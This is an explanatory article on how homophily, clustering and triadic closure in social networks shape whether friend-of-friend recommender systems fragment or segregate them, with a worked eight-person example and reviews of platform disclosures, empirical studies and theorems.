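# How homophily and clustering in a social network shape the polarising effects of recommender systems

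## What are homophily, clustering and fragmentation?

A social network is a set of people and the ties between them, such as friendships on Facebook, follows on X or connections on LinkedIn. In most social networks, people tend to have ties to others who resemble them (homophily), and a person's contacts tend to know one another (clustering). Social media platforms draw on both tendencies when they suggest new contacts. In *How Recommendation Algorithms Shape Social Networks*, Veider, Jäger and Tang (2026) simulated such suggestions and concluded that they break a network into more pieces, above all where clustering is high and people mostly seek out their own side. A more general question is whether a network that is already homophilic and clustered splits more easily once a recommender changes its ties.

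The word "split" can mean three things. Fragmentation means that no path of ties leads from one part of the network to another. Segregation means that few ties cross between groups, and polarisation means that people's opinions move apart. Writers on the subject often switch between these meanings, so an example small enough to count by hand is useful.

### A network of eight people

Suppose eight people disagree about a new bypass. Ada, Ben, Cleo and Dan want it, and Eve, Finn, Gita and Hugo do not. Ada, Ben and Cleo all know one another, and Cleo also knows Dan. Finn, Gita and Hugo all know one another, and Finn also knows Eve. The only tie between the two sides is between Dan and Eve. The network has nine ties in all and forms two triangles joined by a chain.

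Homophily, written h, is the share of ties that join people of the same opinion. Here, eight of the nine ties do, so h is 0.89. If the ties fell at random, h would be about 0.43, because 12 of the 28 possible pairs agree about the bypass. However, h does not show why people who agree are tied. Dan may know Cleo because he likes people who agree with him (choice homophily), or the two may have met at a firm where nearly everyone wants the bypass (induced homophily). The distinction matters for recommenders because they change whom people get to meet.

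The clustering coefficient measures how often two people who share a contact also know each other. Ada and Ben both know Cleo and know each other, while Ada and Dan both know Cleo but have no tie. The network contains twelve cases of two people sharing a contact, and the two know each other in six of them, so the coefficient is 0.50. Triadic closure is the forming of a tie between two people who already share a contact, as would happen if Ada and Dan became friends.

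Modularity measures how strongly a network divides into communities. It is the share of ties that fall inside the groups minus the share expected if everyone kept their current number of contacts but the contacts were random. For the two camps, that is 0.89 minus 0.50, or 0.39.

A connected part of a network is a set of people who can all reach one another along ties, however long the route. Ada can reach Hugo through Cleo, Dan, Eve and Finn, so the network has one part.

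Now a recommender suggests a friend of a friend to Dan. The candidates are Ada and Ben, whom Cleo knows, and Finn, whom Eve knows. Suppose Dan either accepts Ben and loses touch with Eve, or accepts Finn and loses touch with Cleo. Network scientists call replacing one tie with another rewiring, and it leaves the number of ties at nine.

| | At the start | Dan replaces Eve with Ben | Dan replaces Cleo with Finn |
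|---|---|---|---|
| Homophily (h) | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Clustering coefficient | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Modularity of the two camps | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.27 |
| Connected parts | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Both replacements split the network in two and raise clustering by the same amount, but homophily rises in one case and falls in the other. When Dan joins Eve and Finn, he leaves Ada, Ben and Cleo cut off from the rest, yet a larger share of ties crosses the divide than before. Counting connected parts alone would not distinguish the two cases.

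After either replacement, nobody in one part of the network has a friend of a friend in the other, so a recommender that suggests only friends of friends can never reconnect the two parts. In *Combining opinion and structural similarity in link recommendations to counter extreme polarization*, Dantas Franco, Couto and colleagues (2026) add a little noise to their simulated recommender so that two people with no shared contacts still have a small chance of meeting.

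Measuring polarisation requires a scale of opinion. Suppose opinions run from −1 to +1, with the four supporters of the bypass at +0.5 and the four opponents at −0.5. Dantas Franco and colleagues measure polarisation as the standard deviation of opinions, roughly the typical distance from the average, which here is 0.5. (Other researchers use other measures.) Neither of Dan's replacements changes this number, at least until people start to influence their new contacts. Conversely, if all nine original ties stay in place but the members of each camp persuade one another to hold firmer views, at +0.9 and −0.9, polarisation rises to 0.9 and the figures in the table's first column don't change.

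Fragmentation and segregation can also occur separately. The original network is heavily segregated, with one crossing tie in nine, but it is in one piece. If instead Ada, Ben, Eve and Finn all know one another, Cleo, Dan, Gita and Hugo all know one another, and there are no other ties, the network has two parts with no path between them. Yet h is 0.33, lower than chance would give, because everyone has more opponents than allies among their contacts.

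An echo chamber is a set of people whose contacts almost all share their opinion. Six of the eight people were in one from the beginning, since only Dan and Eve had any contact on the other side. An echo chamber can therefore exist in a network that has not fragmented.

### How a recommender chooses whom to suggest

A people recommender suggests whom to befriend or follow, as in "People you may know". It usually works in two steps. It first collects a manageable set of candidates, because scoring hundreds of millions of strangers for every user is impractical, and then ranks them. Most of the classic methods for either step use only the shape of the network, and Dan's case shows how they differ.

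The simplest score counts the contacts two people share. Ada, Ben and Finn each share one contact with Dan, so they tie. The Jaccard index divides that count by the number of distinct contacts the two people have between them, which lowers the scores of people with many contacts. Dan and Ada have three distinct contacts between them, while Dan and Finn have four, so Ada and Ben score higher than Finn. The Adamic–Adar score weights each shared contact by one divided by the logarithm of how many contacts that person has, on the view that a mutual friend with few friends is better evidence of a real link. Finn scores highest on this measure because Eve, the contact he shares with Dan, has two contacts, while Cleo, the contact Ada and Ben share with Dan, has three.

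Personalised PageRank takes into account paths longer than two steps. A walker starts at Dan and follows ties at random, but at each step has a 15% chance of jumping back to Dan. Each person's score is the share of time the walker spends with them. Finn again ranks first, narrowly, and Gita and Hugo score above zero although they share no contacts with Dan.

| Candidate for Dan | Side | Common neighbours | Jaccard index | Adamic–Adar | Personalised PageRank |
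|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada, Ben (each) | Same | 1 | 0.33 | 0.91 | 0.096 |
| Finn | Other | 1 | 0.25 | 1.44 | 0.104 |
| Gita, Hugo (each) | Other | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.051 |

The winner here means little, because with eight people the ranking depends on whether Cleo has two friends or three. But the table shows that "friend-of-friend recommendation" covers several rules, and that two of them can recommend people from opposite camps to the same user.

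None of these scores uses anyone's opinion directly, but they depend on ties, and a 0.89 share of the ties join people who agree about the bypass. Across the whole network, six pairs of people share a contact without knowing each other, and four of those pairs agree, a share of 0.67. Among all 19 pairs without a tie, only four agree, a share of 0.21. Friend-of-friend suggestions therefore favour like-minded people far more than random introductions would, but less than the existing ties do. Whether such a recommender counts as divisive depends a good deal on whether one compares it with random introductions or with existing ties.

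*The Effect of People Recommenders on Echo Chambers and Polarization* (Cinus, Minici and colleagues, 2021) tests several such methods in one simulation. Its version of the Jaccard index compares the accounts a user follows with the accounts that follow the candidate, which suits networks where ties have a direction. The paper also tests SALSA, which Twitter used for its "Who to follow" feature. SALSA takes the accounts with the highest personalised PageRank around a user, collects everyone those accounts follow, and passes scores back and forth between the two sets until the scores settle. The simulation also includes an idealised recommender that ignores the network and matches people by closeness of opinion. Researchers call this closeness opinion similarity, and they call the likeness revealed by shared contacts structural similarity.

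Large platforms have since moved to learned models, but at least one still uses an older score alongside them. *Scaling Graph Neural Networks for Friend Recommendation* (Utushkin, Ovsiannikov and D'yakonov, 2026) describes the system at VK, a Russian social network, which covers 194 million users and 28 billion friendships. Adamic–Adar helps to collect the candidates, along with counts of user behaviour and a learned search. A graph neural network then helps to rank them. It represents each user as a list of numbers and updates that list by mixing in the lists of the user's friends, and of their friends, so people with overlapping surroundings tend to end up with similar lists. VK's engineers trained the network on past suggestions, counting a suggestion as correct if the user added the person.

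Utushkin and colleagues then removed inputs from the model to see which mattered. They scored each version on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 means that the model always ranks a person the user went on to add above one the user passed over. The model scored 0.524 with only age, gender and number of friends as input, 0.600 with only a learned code for each user, and 0.628 with both. They conclude that the graph carries more information than the profile. In a two-week experiment on live traffic, users who got the new ranking added 16% more friends from recommendations than users who got the old one. They did not record whether the new friends were more alike, but the result leaves little doubt that a better ranking changes the network.

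This model does not take opinions as input, and it probably does not need to. Where ties follow opinion, a model that learns from ties can also learn the opinion groups. The same applies to the system in Twitter's 2022 paper *Model-based candidate generation for account recommendations*. It was trained with existing follows as the ground truth, so it learned to predict whatever homophily those follows contained.

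### What Meta, X and LinkedIn disclose

According to Dantas Franco and colleagues, the platforms cite shared connections and common interests in their public explanations. That summary fits Meta well but X less well.

According to Meta's *Facebook People You May Know AI system*, last updated in December 2024, the people Facebook considers suggesting can include friends of a user's friends and members of the same groups. Most of the signals used to rank these candidates are unrelated to similarity. They concern how active the suggested person is, how many requests that person has accepted or left pending, and whether that person uploaded the user's contact details. One signal, for users in the United States, is the ratio of mutual friends to total friends, which is close to a Jaccard index. The structure of the network therefore seems to matter mostly when Facebook selects candidates, before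 it ranks them. Instagram is similar. According to Meta's *Instagram Suggested Accounts AI system*, its candidates include followers of accounts the user already follows, accounts popular in the user's region and accounts related to recent interests, and the number of mutual friends helps to rank them.

X puts more weight on contact lists and behaviour. X's *Account Recommendations* lists uploaded phone and email contacts, location, language, likes, reposts, mentions and profile views as sources of candidates. It includes whom a user follows as a ranking signal, but does not mention the number of shared contacts. The emphasis, at least, has changed since 2010, when Twitter, as X was then called, introduced its first suggestions by pointing to the people a user follows "and the people they follow".

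LinkedIn's account of its connection suggestions is the most scattered. At QCon San Francisco (2018), a software conference, its engineers summed up the idea as "Friends of my Friends are likely to be my Friends". By 2021 the company's signals included shared connections, profile details, employer, industry, education and imported address books, according to VentureBeat's *LinkedIn says it reduced bias in its connection suggestion algorithm*. InfoQ's *LinkedIn's Migration Journey to Serve Billions of Users* (2025) reports a talk in which Nishant Lakshmikanth, an engineering manager at LinkedIn, said the current system searches for members with similar numerical profiles, then ranks them using graph neural networks and other models. The ranking scores each possible connection from both the sender's and the recipient's side.

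None of the companies publishes how much weight it gives each signal. An outsider can learn that Facebook considers mutual friends, but not how much they matter compared with, say, a high acceptance rate. Simulations therefore tend to use a single signal on its own, which real systems do not do.

### Ranked feeds and the attention budget

People recommenders change who has a tie to whom. Feed ranking uses existing ties to select and order the posts a user sees. Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, from June 2026, describes a system that first gathers posts from a user's friends, groups and followed pages. A quick model narrows these to about 500, further models predict how the user will respond to each, and the system orders the posts by the resulting score. Suggested posts from strangers come from a separate system. If Dan drops his tie to Eve, her posts leave his feed. If he keeps the tie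 but the ranking always puts her posts near the bottom, he may still hardly ever see what she thinks.

That second possibility is the main justification for a rule, shared by most simulations, that a person who gains a tie also loses one. Cinus and colleagues call the reason an attention budget, meaning that people have limited time and interact with only a few of their many nominal contacts. In their model, a person who follows a new account drops an old one at random. The rule also keeps the number of ties constant, so any effect must come from where the ties go. Dantas Franco and colleagues adopt the same rule. A "tie" in these models is best understood as an active contact, since Facebook does not delete an old friend when a user accepts a new one.

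The network can fragment only if Dan drops ties, because adding ties never cuts a path. If he accepts one of his three friends of friends at random and drops one of his two old contacts at random, three of the six equally likely outcomes split the network. If the recommender instead suggests any of the five people he does not know, five of the ten outcomes split it. The risk of a split is one half in both cases, so the friend-of-friend rule makes no difference to it here.

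Whether replacing ties splits the network depends on whom people drop. In adaptive voter models, which include the simulation by Veider and colleagues, people either copy a neighbour's opinion or replace a tie. In the version in *Early fragmentation in the adaptive voter model on directed networks* (2011), they drop contacts who disagree with them and link to people who agree. The model can end only with everyone holding the same opinion or with the network broken into parts that each agree internally. Under that rule, if Dan replaces a tie, he always drops Eve and links to Ada or Ben, which splits the network.

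## How divided are social networks before a recommender acts?

How easily a choice like Dan's could split a real network depends on how many ties already cross its divide. Researchers have measured this most thoroughly for party politics in the United States, where voter records are public and include names, addresses and often a party. They can use these records to compare a person's neighbours with the people that person follows online.

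### Neighbours and follows

Brown, Ventura and colleagues (2025), in *The relationship between offline partisan geographical segregation and online partisan segregation*, matched nearly a million Twitter users to a file of 180 million voters, keeping only users whose name and city matched exactly one voter. They measured each person's offline isolation as the share of same-party voters among the 1,000 nearest neighbours, and online isolation as the share of same-party accounts among those the person followed. Followed accounts rarely state a party, so the researchers inferred each account's party from the politicians and political organisations it followed.

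| Share of same-party contacts | 10th percentile | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats, neighbours | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Democrats, accounts followed | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Republicans, neighbours | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Republicans, accounts followed | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

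In both parties, the typical user's neighbours were more likely to share the user's party than the accounts the user followed. Democrats' figures were higher partly because Twitter users leaned Democratic. Adding the two parties' same-party shares together roughly removes this effect of group size, since they would total about 1 if party made no difference to who was in contact with whom. The medians exceed that total by about 0.28 for offline neighbours and 0.17 for accounts followed online.

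The most isolated Republicans are an exception. At the 90th percentile, 88% of the accounts they followed were Republican, compared with 77% of their neighbours. Republicans over 60 were the only demographic group whose typical member was more isolated online than offline. Republicans in dense cities and Democrats in very sparsely populated areas also had more fellow partisans on Twitter than in their neighbourhoods, presumably because few lived nearby.

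The offline figures describe neighbours, who are not necessarily friends. Brown and colleagues surveyed 2,270 people and found that those who reported one-sided neighbourhoods also tended to report one-sided acquaintances and co-workers, but this correlation does not show that the partisan shares are equal across these groups. If people pick their friends partly by party, their friends will be more uniform than their neighbours, and the true gap between offline and online is larger than the table implies. The online measure probably also understates the gap. It assigned a party only to accounts that followed at least three of the listed politicians and organisations, so it leaves out accounts with little interest in politics, which are likely to be less sorted by party.

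The result also agrees with older work on news. Gentzkow and Shapiro found in *Ideological Segregation Online and Offline* that Americans' online news audiences were more segregated than most offline news audiences, but much less so than people's face-to-face contacts with neighbours, co-workers and family.

Follows among ordinary users look only mildly partisan. *Who Follows Whom?* (Quintana-Mathé, Guo and colleagues, 2026) matched 1.05 million Twitter accounts to voter records and collected the 17.5 million follows among them between September 2020 and January 2021. Follows were more likely within groups than between them, after adjusting for how many accounts each group follows and how many followers it attracts. The ratio of the two likelihoods was 2.1 for Democrats and 1.6 for Republicans, compared with 4.3 for African-Americans and 4.4 for Hispanic users. Users of the same age were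 about three times as likely to be connected as users 20 years apart.

In a large network with two camps of equal size, these ratios of 2.1 and 1.6 correspond to h values of 0.68 and 0.62, where 0.50 would be expected by chance. The example network of eight people is far more divided than Twitter was, since two people on the same side of the bypass dispute are nearly eleven times as likely to have a tie as two people on opposite sides.

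Twitter was also much harder to split. The most-followed 1% of accounts in this network received 42% of the follows. If a Democrat and a Republican follow the same popular account, a path joins them, and losing one tie will rarely remove every path between them. Ada and Hugo, by contrast, are connected only through the tie between Dan and Eve.

### Platforms and kinds of tie

Evidence on other platforms is mostly older. In 2021 Cinelli and colleagues compared Facebook, Twitter, Reddit and Gab, a small network popular with the American far right. They found that like-minded clusters dominated interactions on Facebook and Twitter, and that news consumption was more segregated on Facebook than on Reddit. Later studies reviewed by Quintana-Mathé and colleagues had broadly similar results. Liberals and conservatives saw and read noticeably different news on Facebook, while Reddit users interacted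 over news across party lines more often than chance would predict.

Some of this difference comes from whether researchers count friendships, follows, reposts or replies as ties. People mostly repost what they agree with, but they often reply to argue. A network of reposts can therefore look sharply divided on a platform where follows are fairly mixed, and a network of replies can look well mixed even when the people in it are arguing with each other.

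Estimates of division also depend on which users are studied. Many earlier studies of Twitter inferred a user's party from political behaviour, such as following politicians. Most users follow no politicians, and those who do are more partisan, so these studies describe a politically active minority. Quintana-Mathé and colleagues instead took party from the voter file, and found that Democrats who had posted about the 2020 election were more homophilic than those who had not. Among Republicans, this was true only of people with more than 50 such posts.

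The voter-file studies are also limited by their age. Brown and colleagues collected their lists of follows in February 2023, a few months after Elon Musk bought Twitter, and Quintana-Mathé and colleagues collected theirs about two years earlier. Neither set of numbers reliably describes X in 2026.

### Why a homophily figure has several possible causes

Choice or opportunity could explain why Dan knows Cleo, but ties between people who agree can have other causes. Ada and Ben may know each other because Cleo introduced them. Ben may have had no opinion until Ada persuaded him. Or Facebook may have suggested Ben to Ada because they both know Cleo. The tie contributes to h in the same way whatever its cause.

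Differences in whom users are likely to encounter explain a good part of the partisan homophily that Quintana-Mathé and colleagues measured. Living in the same state made one user four times as likely to follow another, even after the researchers adjusted for the number of people living between them. Accounting for where users lived reduced the estimated homophily of Democrats by 43% and that of Republicans by 30%. People tend to follow others nearby, perhaps because they share a local sports team or already know each other, and American neighbourhoods are sorted by party. Similarity in age, race and sex explained a further, smaller part of the homophily.

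The recent rise in partisan segregation between US neighbourhoods came mainly from new voters joining the electorate and existing voters changing party, rather than from people moving house. Jacob Brown, Cantoni and colleagues found this using records of 143 million voters in *Sources and Extent of Rising Partisan Segregation in the U.S.* Voters may have switched because their neighbours persuaded them, but a shared event such as a factory closing could also have changed the minds of a whole town.

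Influence is especially hard to separate from homophily. Most researchers have only a single snapshot of a network, and Cosma Shalizi and Andrew Thomas proved in 2011 that nobody can distinguish influence from homophily in a snapshot without making assumptions about how the network's ties arose.

Triadic closure can produce groups even where people have no preference for similar others, and in mathematical models repeated closure can strengthen existing homophily. Closure may also begin with something the platform displays. Smith, Green and colleagues (2025) studied bursts of new follows on Twitter and found that when a user amplified someone else's posts, that user's followers became more likely to follow the person amplified. The new triangle looks like an introduction by a mutual friend, but a repost in a feed may have been enough to create it.

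### Separating groups from triangles

Some of these causes leave different traces in a network. *Disentangling homophily, community structure and triadic closure in networks* (Peixoto, 2021) presents a method that estimates, from one snapshot, which ties arose from group membership and which from triadic closure. The method assumes that the network grew in two stages and infers those stages from the snapshot.

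In the first stage, people belong to groups, and the chance of a tie between two people depends on their groups and on how many contacts each has. This is a stochastic block model, and Peixoto calls the ties it produces seminal. In the second stage, any two contacts of a person u who do not yet know each other become connected with probability p_u. Later rounds of closure can build on ties from earlier rounds. An observer of the finished network sees the ties but not which stage produced each one.

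An algorithm then samples possible histories. It repeatedly proposes a small change, such as relabelling a tie as a closure or moving someone to another group, and accepts or rejects it based on how probable the new history is compared with the old one. After many rounds, the share of sampled histories in which a tie is seminal serves as the probability that it was seminal.

A model with more groups can nearly always fit a network more closely, so Peixoto penalises complexity using the description length, Σ = −ln P(network, history). This is the amount of information needed to specify both the network and a proposed account of how it formed. If Σ₁ is the description length for groups alone and Σ₂ the length for groups plus closure, the odds in favour of closure are e^(Σ₁ − Σ₂), provided the two models were considered equally probable beforehand.

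To test the method, Peixoto connected 100 people at random, with no groups, and then closed triangles with a probability of 0.8. A model with groups alone found five spurious communities, while the combined model correctly found a single group. The combined model also distinguished seminal ties from closures with a score of 0.92 on the scale that VK's engineers used, where guessing scores 0.5.

| Real network | Communities found with groups alone | Communities found with groups and closure |
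|---|---|---|
| Students cooperating on homework | 9 | 1 |
| High-school friendships | 26 | 9 |
| Collaborations between network scientists | 27 | 3 |
| Games between American college football teams | 11 | 11 |

In the homework network, closure explains all the apparent communities. Students worked with their partners' partners and showed no sign of preferring any particular set of classmates. The high school network still has some real divisions after accounting for closure, mostly between grades, but one tight cluster of eighth-graders consists of the friends of a single student. The football network has many triangles, but closure isn't needed to explain them because teams in the same conference play each other anyway. The description length for that network is 1,761.1 with groups alone and 1,767.6 with closure added, so the odds are about 665 to 1 against closure.

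A high clustering coefficient or high modularity is therefore weak evidence that people prefer to connect with people like themselves. A measure of community structure may also partly measure clustering, which matters for any claim that clustering makes a network vulnerable to recommenders.

Peixoto's method groups people in whatever way best explains their ties, and these groups need not correspond to opinions. It also doesn't show whether a seminal tie came from choice or from living on the same street, or whether a closure tie came from a mutual friend's introduction or from "People you may know". The method gets more out of a snapshot than Shalizi and Thomas's proof would otherwise allow by assuming that ties form in two stages, so its results depend on that account being roughly right.

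### What people do when a stranger follows them

Experiments can isolate preference by controlling who meets whom. For *Shared partisanship dramatically increases social tie formation in a Twitter field experiment* (2021), Mosleh, Martel and colleagues created eight accounts that looked like they belonged to ordinary people and differed only in which party they supported and how strongly. They randomly assigned 842 Twitter users to be followed by one of these accounts and counted how many followed back.

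In an experiment that randomly assigned accounts to follow users, the users were nearly three times as likely to follow back an account from their own party as one from the other party. The difference was 9.3 percentage points, which implies that roughly 14% followed back a same-party stranger and 5% followed back a stranger from the other party. Democrats and Republicans were equally selective, and it made little difference whether the account displayed its party loyalty strongly or weakly. Because the assignment was random, the gap can't be explained by geography, mutual friends or a recommender.

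If everyone behaved this way and met both parties equally often, about three quarters of new ties would stay within a party, more than the 0.62 to 0.68 implied by the follower network. The two figures are compatible because the researchers recruited people who had retweeted MSNBC or Fox News and used invented accounts that announced a party in the profile, while most people are less political and most accounts reveal less. Quintana-Mathé and colleagues object that the experiment covers only whether people return a follow. They think that most users follow accounts for their content, and that similarity is largely a by-product. Their data do not test this directly, but the modest partisan homophily in the whole network is consistent with it. The experiment also fell well short of its planned sample of 6,000 because Twitter stopped the accounts from following more people after two days.

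People also divide a network by cutting ties. According to *Blocking of counter-partisan accounts drives political assortment on Twitter* (2024), users block accounts from the other party more readily than accounts from their own. This gives some support to models in which people drop those who disagree with them, although blocking is a much stronger act than losing touch.

A later experiment, *Tendencies toward triadic closure* (Mosleh, Eckles and Rand, 2025), tested whether people connect with a friend's friend because of the shared friend, or only because such people tend to meet and to have things in common. *The invisible handshake*, the researchers' summary for the Oxford Internet Institute, describes the design. The researchers used invented accounts to follow ordinary users and waited for some to follow back. They then picked out people who followed one of those users and had no other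 link to the invented account. In one condition, they followed these people from that account, with the mutual contact visible on its profile. In the comparison condition, they first removed the link by briefly blocking and unblocking the user in the middle, or used a different account that had never had one.

One visible mutual contact raised the rate of following back by 35%. *Tendencies toward triadic closure* found that the effect was larger when the person had interacted more with the mutual contact. The effect is still much smaller than the rate of closure in observational data would suggest. Most triangles in real networks must therefore come from something other than a preference for closing them, such as shared interests or repeated exposure.

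A mutual friend therefore affects which suggestions a user receives more than whether the user accepts them. In the network of eight people, four of the six friend-of-friend pairs agree about the bypass. If people accept allies three times as readily as opponents, 12 in every 14 accepted suggestions will join allies, a share of 0.86. If the recommender instead chose at random from all 19 unconnected pairs, the share would be only 0.44 with the same preference for allies, because most of those pairs are opponents. Suggesting friends of friends to people who prefer allies thus comes close to reproducing the network's original share of 0.89.

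### What "pre-existing" can mean

Twitter had been suggesting accounts for about ten years when Quintana-Mathé and colleagues collected their data, and they point out that accepting a suggestion tends to close a triangle. Feeds also affect whom people follow. *Offline partisan segregation exceeds online echo chambers in the United States*, an updated version of a study by Brown, Ventura and colleagues, cites a field experiment in which people assigned to Twitter's algorithmic feed, rather than a chronological one, went on to follow more conservative accounts. Because Twitter leaned Democratic, this probably gave many users more contact across party lines.

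In a simulation, the modeller sets the starting network, so "pre-existing" structure is exactly what was there before the recommender acted. In platform data, the term can mean only structure that existed before the next recommendation. If earlier recommendations increased clustering, blaming a later split on pre-existing clustering attributes to users something the platform partly caused. A recommender may also appear to change a measured network little because it has already caused most of the change. To determine how much of the structure a recommender created, researchers need to observe the network before and after its launch.

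The neighbourhood figures are the closest thing to a baseline without a recommender, but they record who lives nearby rather than whom people would have befriended. After a decade of suggestions, Twitter users still followed a more mixed set of people than they lived among. This is reassuring, but their follows might have been even more mixed without the recommender.

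## Does recommending friends of friends increase segregation?

Twitter's recommendations could have made its follower network more or less segregated. The effect of friend-of-friend suggestions is easier to isolate if everyone's group stays fixed and only the ties change, which leaves out the changes of opinion that other models allow. Researchers have long studied this problem as triadic closure, because a recommender that suggests friends of friends connects people as a mutual friend would by introducing them. With the groups fixed, segregation rises whenever h does.

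### The usual argument

Most researchers expected closure to reinforce homophily. If nearly all of Ada's friends support the bypass, nearly all of their friends probably do too. Each introduction adds another supporter to her circle, making it more uniform before the next introduction. Murase, Jo and colleagues (2019), in *Structural transition in social networks*, credit Gueorgi Kossinets and Duncan Watts with the general idea that even a weak preference for similar people can grow over time in this way.

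Murase and colleagues simulated 50,000 people, each with several fixed traits such as religion or language. To form a tie, a person picked one of their own traits at random and looked for someone who shared it, either in the whole population or among friends of friends. Each introduction also strengthened the ties involved, and people met others more often through their strong ties. With few traits, the population divided into communities whose members matched on almost everything. When each trait had five possible values, this division broke down at about four traits, when only about 80 people shared any one combination and exact matches became hard to find.

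Closure alone did not produce the division. The division disappeared when the researchers switched off introductions through friends, but also when they kept the introductions and stopped ties from strengthening with use. The rule for closure also favoured similar people, since a mutual friend could introduce two people only if all three shared the chosen trait. The simulation therefore does not show that closure segregates a network when people are indifferent to whom they meet.

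### What closing one triangle does

Abebe, Immorlica and colleagues (2022) argue in *On the Effect of Triadic Closure on Network Segregation* that, contrary to the usual expectation, connecting friends of friends does not increase segregation. In their block model, two people have a tie with probability p if they belong to the same group and q if they belong to different groups. There is homophily if p is greater than q. After the network forms, they pick a random open triangle, meaning two people who share a contact but have no tie, and close it by adding the tie.

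Their first theorem is that closing a random open triangle raises the expected share of cross-group ties if and only if there is homophily. It holds for any number of groups of any relative size, as long as the groups are large. The proof uses the fact that closing a triangle makes the network more mixed if the ratio of cross-group to same-group open triangles is higher than the ratio of cross-group to same-group ties. Counting open triangles and ties in the block model shows that the first ratio is higher exactly when p exceeds q.

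Abebe and colleagues explain the result by noting that similar people tend to have ties already, so two people who share a friend but don't know each other may well be dissimilar. A simpler explanation applies in a large network where most people know only a tiny fraction of the others. Suppose there are two equal groups and a share h of everyone's ties stay within their own group. A friend belongs to the other group with probability 1 − h. A friend of a friend belongs to the other group if exactly one of the two ties connecting them is between groups, which has probability 2h(1 − h). This probability is 2h times as high, so it is higher whenever there is homophily (h > 1/2). At h = 0.8, 20% of a person's friends belong to the other group, compared with 32% of their friends' friends.

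The second theorem compares closing a triangle with adding a tie between two random people who don't have one. The answer is then the opposite, and closure produces less mixing whenever there is homophily. Half of random strangers belong to the other group, compared with 32% of friends of friends. The same is true in the network of eight people, where closing a random open triangle would raise the expected share of cross-group ties from 11% to 13%, while adding a random missing tie would raise it to 18%.

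Random strangers are an unrealistic comparison, because people also favour their own group when they meet strangers. Abebe and colleagues consider a third baseline, a random tie in which each possible same-group tie is γ times as likely to form as each cross-group one. For any homophilic network, some value of γ makes such a tie mix the groups exactly as much as closing a triangle does. With two equal groups and h = 0.8, that value is about 2.1. If people favour their own group by more than this when they meet strangers, closing a random triangle mixes the network more than those meetings would.

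The right baseline depends on the question. A researcher asking whether a recommender makes a network more segregated than it already is should compare its recommendations with existing ties. A platform deciding what to recommend should compare friends of friends with its other options. Measuring the effect of an existing recommender requires knowing whom its users would otherwise have met, and many of them would have met friends of friends anyway.

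Abebe and colleagues also looked at eigenvector centrality, which gives people high scores if their contacts have high scores. In a network with a majority and a minority, closing a random triangle raises the minority's average centrality relative to the majority's if and only if there is homophily, the same condition under which it raises the share of cross-group ties.

### Growing networks and a test on citations

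One closed triangle changes little, so Abebe and colleagues also studied a model in which closure continues as the network grows. It extends a model by the economists Matthew Jackson and Brian Rogers. Each newcomer first makes N_S ties within their own group and N_D ties to other groups, then adds N_F ties to friends of those first friends. A share α of the added ties come through first friends in the newcomer's own group. With two groups, the share of cross-group ties approaches

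(N_D + (1 − α)N_F) / (N_S + N_D + 2(1 − α)N_F).

Suppose newcomers make ten ties. If they make all ten in the first phase, eight with their own group and two with the other, 20% of ties cross groups. If they make only five in the first phase, four with their own group and one with the other, and find the remaining five through friends with α at 0.8, the long-run share is 2/7, or 29%. Abebe and colleagues prove that whenever the first phase is homophilic, replacing some first-phase ties with the same number of friend-of-friend ties raises the share that cross groups.

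In this model, if a platform gives newcomers more initial contacts in other groups, later arrivals find those contacts through the newcomers, so an earlier change has a larger effect over the period of the intervention. If the platform then stops intervening and the network keeps growing, the effect on the overall share of contacts between groups fades.

The researchers tested the model on citations between papers published from 2015 to 2020, mostly in computer science and neighbouring subjects. They grouped papers by main field of study, and treated finding a paper through the references of one already cited as meeting a friend of a friend. The data do not show which citations arose this way, so the researchers considered every assignment consistent with the order and links of the papers, and estimated the parameters that fitted best overall, separately for six clusters of fields. The share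 of citations crossing between fields moved towards the value the formula predicted in every cluster except artificial intelligence.

They then set N_F to zero in the fitted formula and concluded that closure accounted for 3–5% of the mixing between fields. This is a weak test of whether closure mixes groups, because when first contacts are homophilic, closure always increases mixing in the formula. The result does suggest that the effect is small in this setting. Citations also differ from friendships, since a paper never drops a reference to make room for another.

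### How choosy can people be?

The theorems assume that all open triangles are equally likely to close. But people can decline recommendations, and they accept some kinds of people more readily than others. The arithmetic below shows how strong that preference must be to cancel out the mixing effect. It does not come from a published paper, though a published result confirms its limiting case.

In a large block model with two equal groups, let h be the share of ties within groups. A friend-of-friend suggestion is someone from the user's own group with probability h² + (1 − h)², since either both steps stay inside the group or both cross. At h = 0.8 this is 0.68, compared with 0.8 among existing friends and 0.5 among strangers. If people accept suggestions from their own group r times as often as suggestions from the other, the odds that a new tie is within the group are r(h² + (1 − h)²) to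 2h(1 − h).

Each time someone accepts a suggestion, they drop one of their existing ties at random, and the odds that this tie was within the group are h to 1 − h. The network becomes more segregated if the first odds are higher than the second, which simplifies to

r > 2h² / (h² + (1 − h)²).

At h = 0.8 the threshold is 1.28/0.68, or about 1.9. If the recommender suggested random strangers instead, the threshold would be h/(1 − h).

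| Current h | Share of friends of friends in own group | Threshold for r, friends of friends | Threshold for r, random strangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.6 | 0.52 | 1.38 | 1.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.58 | 1.69 | 2.33 |
| 0.8 | 0.68 | 1.88 | 4.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.82 | 1.98 | 9.00 |

The last two columns differ most in highly segregated networks. Random suggestions counteract segregation more strongly as h rises, because half of them are still between groups. Friends of friends increasingly come from a person's own group as h rises, so the threshold for suggesting them never exceeds 2. If people prefer their own group by three to one, random suggestions would bring h to 0.75 and hold it there, while friend-of-friend suggestions would push it to 1, leaving no ties between the two groups.

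The difference is smaller when the ratio is below 2. At a ratio of 1.5, h settles at 0.63 with friend-of-friend suggestions and 0.60 with random ones. At a ratio of 1.8, the values are 0.75 and 0.64.

Democrats and Republicans did not separate completely on Twitter, although the ratio of nearly three to one in the follow-back experiment, taken at face value, implies that friend-of-friend suggestions would gradually cause this. That ratio is above the threshold at every level of h, and the threshold is only about 1.5 or 1.6 for Twitter, where h was between 0.62 and 0.68. However, the experiment's participants were unusually partisan, and many follows don't come from friend-of-friend suggestions.

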